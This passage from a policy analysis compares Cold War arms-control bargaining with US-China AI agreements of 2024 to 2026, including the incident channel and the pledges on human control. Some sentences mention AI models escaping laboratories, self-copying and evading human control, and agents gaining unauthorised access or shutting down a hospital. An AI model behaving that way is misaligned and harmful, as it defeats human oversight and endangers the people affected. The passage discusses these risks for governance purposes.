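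Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan five days after Baruch's speech.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After international controls are working | Within three months |
| How others would know | An international authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest | A UN committee works out methods of control |
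| What happens to violators | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

The Soviet government wanted the ban before the controls, which Americans took as a request to disarm before they could check whether anyone else had. The United States was also bringing its army home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, gives this as one reason Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Gromyko did little to reassure the Americans. In July he told a committee that they greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. He added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed them.

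The following February, Gromyko was still calling the American proposals "one-sided" and said they came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14*, 1947). By then the plan had no chance of being adopted, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The commission had approved a report containing Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

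Soviet archives later revealed private cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, with the Americans making the same criticism, Molotov proposed adding special inspection bodies to the Soviet offer, and Stalin agreed. American suspicion had improved the offer, at least on paper. But Holloway does not take the two men's careful attention as a sign that they wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

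The American record is little better. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. Historians doubt that Baruch himself was ever strongly committed to international control. While he was proposing that the world pool its knowledge of uranium, the American government was secretly trying to corner the supply. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the trust set up for this purpose controlled 97% of the world's output.

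Yet the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the other experts who wrote the earlier plan that Baruch adapted seem to have believed that it would work. The American offer thus came from both sincere and cynical people, and a Soviet diplomat who assumed they all had the same motives would have misjudged some of them.

Both plans fit Spanier and Nogee's description, since each contained something the other side was almost sure to refuse. But the side proposing such a term may also have needed it. An American government that only feared Soviet cheating would still have insisted on inspection. Inspection thorough enough to reassure it would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants, making them easier for American bombers to target, so two sincere governments might also have failed to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure. The failure is therefore weak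 evidence that mixed motives alone prevent agreement.

### A test ban that China called a fraud

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had a much narrower purpose. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect from outside the testing country, but an underground test mostly produces a tremor, which in 1963 was hard to tell from an earthquake. Western negotiators wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, and Gromyko, by then foreign minister, refused, according to Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban* (1963). The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not check them.

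The treaty also suited the countries that wrote it. They had already learned a great deal from testing in the open and could go on testing underground, while a newcomer would have to start underground, which was harder. The Chinese government, about a year from its first test, noticed this at once. It called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and said that the three powers wanted to consolidate their nuclear monopoly. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963) shows that Chen, who was also foreign minister, used the word "fraud" in private too. He was talking to Pakistan's ambassador, whose government China hoped to keep from signing, so the record does not prove that he believed the charge.

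In August the State Department dismissed as propaganda a Chinese charge that Washington and Moscow were colluding to keep China from getting the bomb, NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported. American documents released decades later make this denial look misleading. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), describe how President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, so China was wrong to think that the two governments had made a deal against it, but the United States had wanted one.

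China also had mixed motives for its offer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons, stop all tests, including underground ones, and dismantle their military bases abroad. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, and the clause on bases would have affected mainly the United States. That clause looks like a joker, a term included because the other side would reject it. After exploding its first bomb in October 1964, China said in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it aimed to break the nuclear monopoly and eliminate nuclear weapons. It promised never to use them first and complained that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing the 1963 test ban treaty.

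The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did not stop China from developing nuclear weapons, and it did not slow the superpowers' weapons programmes much. But the three original parties stopped testing in the open air, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. They kept to the treaty even though at least one of them hoped to use it against China, because each could see whether the others were complying.

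China changed its policy much later. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts as nuclear powers only the five countries, including China, that had tested a bomb before 1967. In July 1996 it suspended its own tests, saying that more than thirty years of work had given it an effective nuclear force for self-defence, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. Two months later it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests. Like the United States, it has not ratified the treaty.

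This history suggests that China was unwilling to accept a limit that left it without nuclear weapons but willing to accept one that left it with enough. Stalin had made much the same choice. An American could read the history less fairly, as evidence that Beijing complains about monopolies only until it can join them. If Chinese leaders apply the same reasoning about limits to frontier AI, they will resist them while they are behind and become more willing to accept them as they catch up. China had time to catch up in nuclear weapons, since 29 years passed between its denunciation of the test ban and its entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

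### Treaties that governments signed to get ahead

The historian John Maurer has studied American officials who supported arms control because they expected it to give the United States an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he distinguishes this purpose from the two scholars usually discuss, getting rid of weapons and making war less likely. People in the same government may support a treaty for different reasons, and the treaty may need support from all of them to pass.

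His main example, which he develops in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), is the agreements that Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972. The Soviet Union was building missiles faster than the United States, so Nixon had good reason to want a freeze on the number of launchers. The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States could keep adding warheads, where it was already ahead.

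Chinese commentators fear something close to this from American AI proposals, but it did not prevent an agreement in 1972. Brezhnev had his own reasons to sign. The Soviet Union kept more launchers than the United States, and both countries limited their missile defences, which spared them an expensive race to overcome each other's.

The American advantage was also brief. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on its own missiles, which were larger and could carry more of them. American critics then complained that the treaty favoured Moscow. Governments that bargain for advantage can misjudge which side a treaty favours, and two rivals may both be willing to sign partly because each thinks it has the better deal.

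### Gorbachev's concessions and American suspicion

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its plan to put new medium-range missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, most of which were already in place. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, later wrote that it was absurd to expect the Soviets to give up existing missiles in return for missiles the Americans had not yet deployed. Many people thought the hawks in the Pentagon liked the idea because the Soviets would refuse. The Soviets rejected the proposal, and their negotiators walked out in 1983 when the American missiles began to arrive.

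Mikhail Gorbachev eventually accepted Ronald Reagan's proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also let American inspectors visit Soviet bases and keep a permanent post outside a missile factory, although Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War.

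Spanier and Nogee's theory does not allow for the other side accepting a joker. A clause is a joker only as long as the other side refuses it, and a new leader with different priorities may accept it. The proposer then has to honour the offer or be seen to withdraw it. Reagan honoured his, and probably wanted to, since he disliked nuclear weapons far more than some of his advisers did. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left it and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

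A year after signing the INF Treaty, Gorbachev went further without asking for anything in return. At the UN on 7 December 1988, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and river-crossing equipment. An army needs these mainly to attack, so in Jervis's terms, Gorbachev was making Soviet forces look more like those of a country that wanted only to defend itself.

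Kydd, whose theory of costly signals was partly an attempt to explain the end of the Cold War, argues that such concessions persuaded Americans that the Soviet Union had changed. The order of events supports him only in part. In May 1988, when a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he replied that he had been talking about "another time, another era". That was six months before the troop cuts, so the cuts cannot explain his change of mind. The INF Treaty could explain it, as could the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which had begun two weeks before he spoke.

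Keren Yarhi-Milo offers a different explanation in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She finds that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, relied heavily on their personal impressions of Gorbachev, while American intelligence analysts paid more attention to Soviet military capabilities. If she is right, the meetings had some of the effect that Kydd credits to the concessions. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Reagan's warmest meetings with Gorbachev took place while Gorbachev was making concessions.

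The next administration was harder to convince. In January 1989, weeks after Gorbachev told the UN he would cut half a million soldiers, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Bush ordered a policy review that took months. The troop cuts could have been meant merely to divide NATO. Most of the remaining doubt disappeared only after Gorbachev allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall later that year, since a Soviet leader with only that aim would hardly have given up East Germany.

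Gorbachev had mixed motives too. Notes of Politburo meetings, published after the Cold War, record his concern about Soviet military spending, and he also wanted the speech to impress Western opinion. An American who explained away the 1988 cuts as Dulles had those of 1956 would have been largely right about the Soviet economy but wrong to ignore the offer, because removing six tank divisions from Eastern Europe made an attack on the West harder, whatever the motive.

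### Where AI resembles the Cold War cases and where it does not

The 1946 dispute over the order of steps has a close parallel in AI. Amodei wants chip controls to stay in place while governments discuss safety, and China objects to such controls on principle in its Global AI Governance Initiative. Each position would require the other country to give up its strongest bargaining advantage early. Smaller, simultaneous steps would reduce this problem, but the Americans and Soviets had trouble designing such steps even for nuclear weapons.

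An agreement on AI would be much harder to check than one on missiles. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers crush or burn them. They can count chips too, but a count does not show how companies use them. A developer who deletes a model in front of inspectors may also have a copy somewhere else.

The nuclear powers could also reach a point where they had enough weapons. Once a country can strike back after any attack, more warheads add little to its safety, so it can accept a limit without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a government. China joined the nuclear treaties after it decided that its arsenal was sufficient, so its example is less encouraging for AI than it looks.

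Governments owned their atomic bombs and missiles, so Truman or Gorbachev could offer to destroy them. Trump cannot offer China a pause at Anthropic or OpenAI in the same way, because private companies own the models and he would need their consent or legal power over them. Chinese leaders have more control over their companies, but those companies compete with one another and with American ones, and many have already given their models away.

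Limiting a technology does more economic harm when it has valuable civilian uses. The missiles that the INF Treaty banned had no peaceful use, and in the 1940s nobody knew whether atomic energy would be worth much. Companies already use AI across the economy, so a broad limit on computing power would cost both countries far more than a ban on one class of missile did. A government could therefore refuse such a limit for economic reasons, without any hostile plan.

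Some differences make cooperation on AI look easier. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and thought their relations were more zero-sum. But they were writing in 2021, before the American controls on advanced chips. They also note that in 1946 the world had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities. No AI accident has come close to that, so leaders asked to accept losses today have to rely much more on predictions.

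The test ban is probably the most useful of the three models, because it banned only tests that outsiders could detect. For AI, the nearest equivalent to an open-air test is the public release of a model, which anyone can notice and examine. Two governments could agree that no company would release a model above a certain level of ability before testing it for specified dangers, and each could check the other's products without sending inspectors.

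The test ban also shows the main weakness of this approach, since the superpowers moved their tests underground. Laboratories that faced limits on releasing models could similarly keep their best ones for internal use, including building the next generation. Underground tests at least spread much less fallout, whereas AI models kept inside a laboratory may escape, as some that TC260 described did.

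## What Washington and Beijing have agreed despite the suspicion

The United States and China have made several agreements about AI since 2024, none of which limits what either country may build. They have supported each other's UN resolutions, declared that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and promised to warn each other about serious AI accidents. Officials in either country could accept these agreements without giving up much, even if they distrusted the other side.

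### Two resolutions at the UN

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote. China co-sponsored it, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the skills and equipment to use AI. The United States supported that resolution, which also passed without a vote.

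Each government got words it wanted into a UN text. The Americans used a phrase from the title of Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese included a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which their diplomats could quote against American chip controls. Washington could accept this because General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Five months later, Washington tightened those controls again.

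The two governments' support for each other's resolutions is weak evidence of trust, because opposing either one would have been awkward. A government that objects to safe AI, or to training for poor countries, has to explain itself to countries whose support it wants.

### Geneva and the promise on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should talk about AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. In their published account, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. In theirs, the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

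American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not negotiable, so China's main complaint had no chance of success. The two sides announced no date for a second meeting, and none took place before Biden left office.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this in 2022, but China apparently had not done so in public. The two leaders agreed on this even though China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

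The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was easy to make, since few leaders want a program to start a nuclear war for them. Neither country can inspect the other's launch software, but a government that broke the promise would endanger itself as well as its rival. A government is most tempted to cheat when it fears a surprise attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, to retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

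The promise also covers only the final decision. If an AI system warns of incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond is still in control, but may have little basis for rejecting the warning.

### The September 2026 summit

The Trump administration restarted talks with China on AI in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a formal government dialogue on AI, SCMP (2026) reported. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

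The next round was part of trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

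Xi reached Washington a few days later. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, as reported in Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries could keep exchanging views on AI and "jointly prevent abuse and misuse", but also asked for an end to "mutual barriers".

The White House announced the result on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of its eight items.

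ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements together, and they match almost word for word. Both announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither used the word "safety", which Siddiqui and colleagues had noticed the Trump administration avoiding in 2025. Leaving it out also meant that translators didn't have to decide whether *anquan* meant "safety" or "security".

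The versions use different names for the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", or SI, Trump's new name for all AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout. Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. A ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

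The two names are harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing by them, but an American official could later argue that an accident with an ordinary system was not a "super intelligence" incident and so needed no warning.

Each government also kept its position on global rules. When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Both men could accept the agreement because it was limited to an exchange of views between two countries.

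### What came of the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet during the Asia-Pacific summit. The Straits Times reported that he wanted the two countries to share ways to test models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Xi and Trump met on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Xi nevertheless called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI. Washington had not published its own account when The Straits Times'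 *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

Bessent described the most specific result in a CNBC interview on 20 November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

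The broad version of the understanding could cover a missile battery that shoots down incoming rockets faster than a person can react, while the narrow one would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Xi's published remark was about AI in general, so the evidence for the military promise is mainly Bessent's account.

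Neither government seems to have reported a separate session of the dialogue in November. The promised exchange may have been the presidents' own conversation, or officials may have met without announcing it.

### What would count as an incident

The White House fact sheet does not define an "incident." It is also unclear what the governments would tell each other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

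VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, put the question to several specialists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

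Triolo also said that each government would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. They would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Without a reporting rule, Washington might learn about an accident at an American company from press reports, just as Beijing would.

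Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel is better suited to accidents. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital and Washington calls to say that nobody ordered it. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the call alone would not show that the shutdown was an accident. It would be more convincing if the Americans also explained how the agent got in and how to block it, because an attacker would not want to help the hospital recover.

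Such help may reveal secrets about the model or about how Americans track it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### What the agreements have in common

The judgements in this table assume that each government does roughly what it promised.

| Agreement | Cost of keeping it | Same burden on both? | Can the other side check? | Effect on the AI lead |
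|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Almost none | Yes | Little to check | None |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Officials' time | Yes | Yes, by attending | None |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Low | Yes | Hardly at all | None |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, 2026 | Time, and some knowledge of testing | Heavier for the side with better tests | Attendance, but not candour | Very small |
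| Incident channel, 2026 | Embarrassment, perhaps secrets | Heavier for the side with more accidents | Only when it learns of an accident some other way | Small |
| Human role in military operations, 2026 | Possibly slower weapons | Yes in wording | Hardly at all | None |

Washington and Beijing have made promises about AI that neither can verify, whereas the parties to the 1963 test ban could check each other's compliance. They can make such promises because neither loses much if the other cheats, so even a very suspicious official has little reason to refuse.

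The military understanding is the most likely exception. If one army waits for human approval and the other secretly does not, the second may react faster in battle. Both governments therefore have a reason to prefer Bessent's narrow version, because a few minutes' delay matters less when deciding whether to begin a large operation than when shooting down a missile.

The September agenda also favours dangers that could hurt both countries and benefit neither government, such as an escaped AI agent or a terrorist with a pathogen. No agreement so far includes a joint slowdown or a change in chip controls, either of which would alter the AI gap between the two countries.

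### What the two countries' own documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for promising topics by comparing what each country had written about AI for readers at home. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies and company papers but leaving out international declarations. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, using categories adapted from an archive at Georgetown University.

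Two of the researchers then separately rated how much the countries agreed on each topic, and resolved differences between their ratings through discussion. They rated the overlap strong if nearly all the passages agreed, moderate if there was agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
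|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilot schemes |

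The moderate ratings hide some large differences. American documents often mentioned AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. A Chinese standards committee included this danger in a draft safety standard in 2024 but removed it from a later one. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human control, and much more in the United States.

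The sample makes the comparison uneven. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, with Biden's executive order a major source, while 115 of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies. The comparison is therefore partly between Chinese corporate papers and an American order that Trump revoked after the analysis was finished, as the paper notes. The Chinese side has changed too, since TC260 now describes loss of control at length.

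The overlap ratings also do not predict what the governments chose to discuss. Transparency and reliability, where overlap was strong, are missing from the September announcements. Bessent's agenda of rogue agents, weapons and model testing mostly covers topics with moderate overlap. Sharing a definition makes a topic easier to discuss but does little to make it urgent. The weak overlap on disclosure may be the more useful finding now, because the incident channel depends on companies telling their governments what went wrong.

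### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

One explanation is that these agreements survive because they do not change the balance of power. What happened in November fits this explanation well. Washington tightened chip controls and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but the presidents still promised to cooperate on AI. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

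Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks dialogue can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

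The other explanation is that small agreements build the habits needed for larger ones. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, made a similar point about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, saying that governments may start with something easy because early results build trust.

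During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a nuclear test ban treaty that August. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments the previous October, and that fear alone could explain the treaty, so the sequence is an uncertain precedent for one agreement leading to another.

The record on AI is mixed as well. If Bessent's account is right, the promise about human control has widened from nuclear weapons in 2024 to major military operations in 2026, and a permanent channel is now supposed to exist. But the Geneva talks had no second round, and another president had to start again two years later. Channels can also fail when governments need them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries now plan a memorandum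 on crisis communication, which suggests they are aware of the problem.

If the two governments are forming a habit of sharing information, they should soon send each other accident reports that could embarrass the sender, not just information already in the press.

Preparing for a channel between the two governments may be useful even if they never use it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wants the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. A government that makes its companies report accidents, so that it has something to share, will also know more about its own laboratories.
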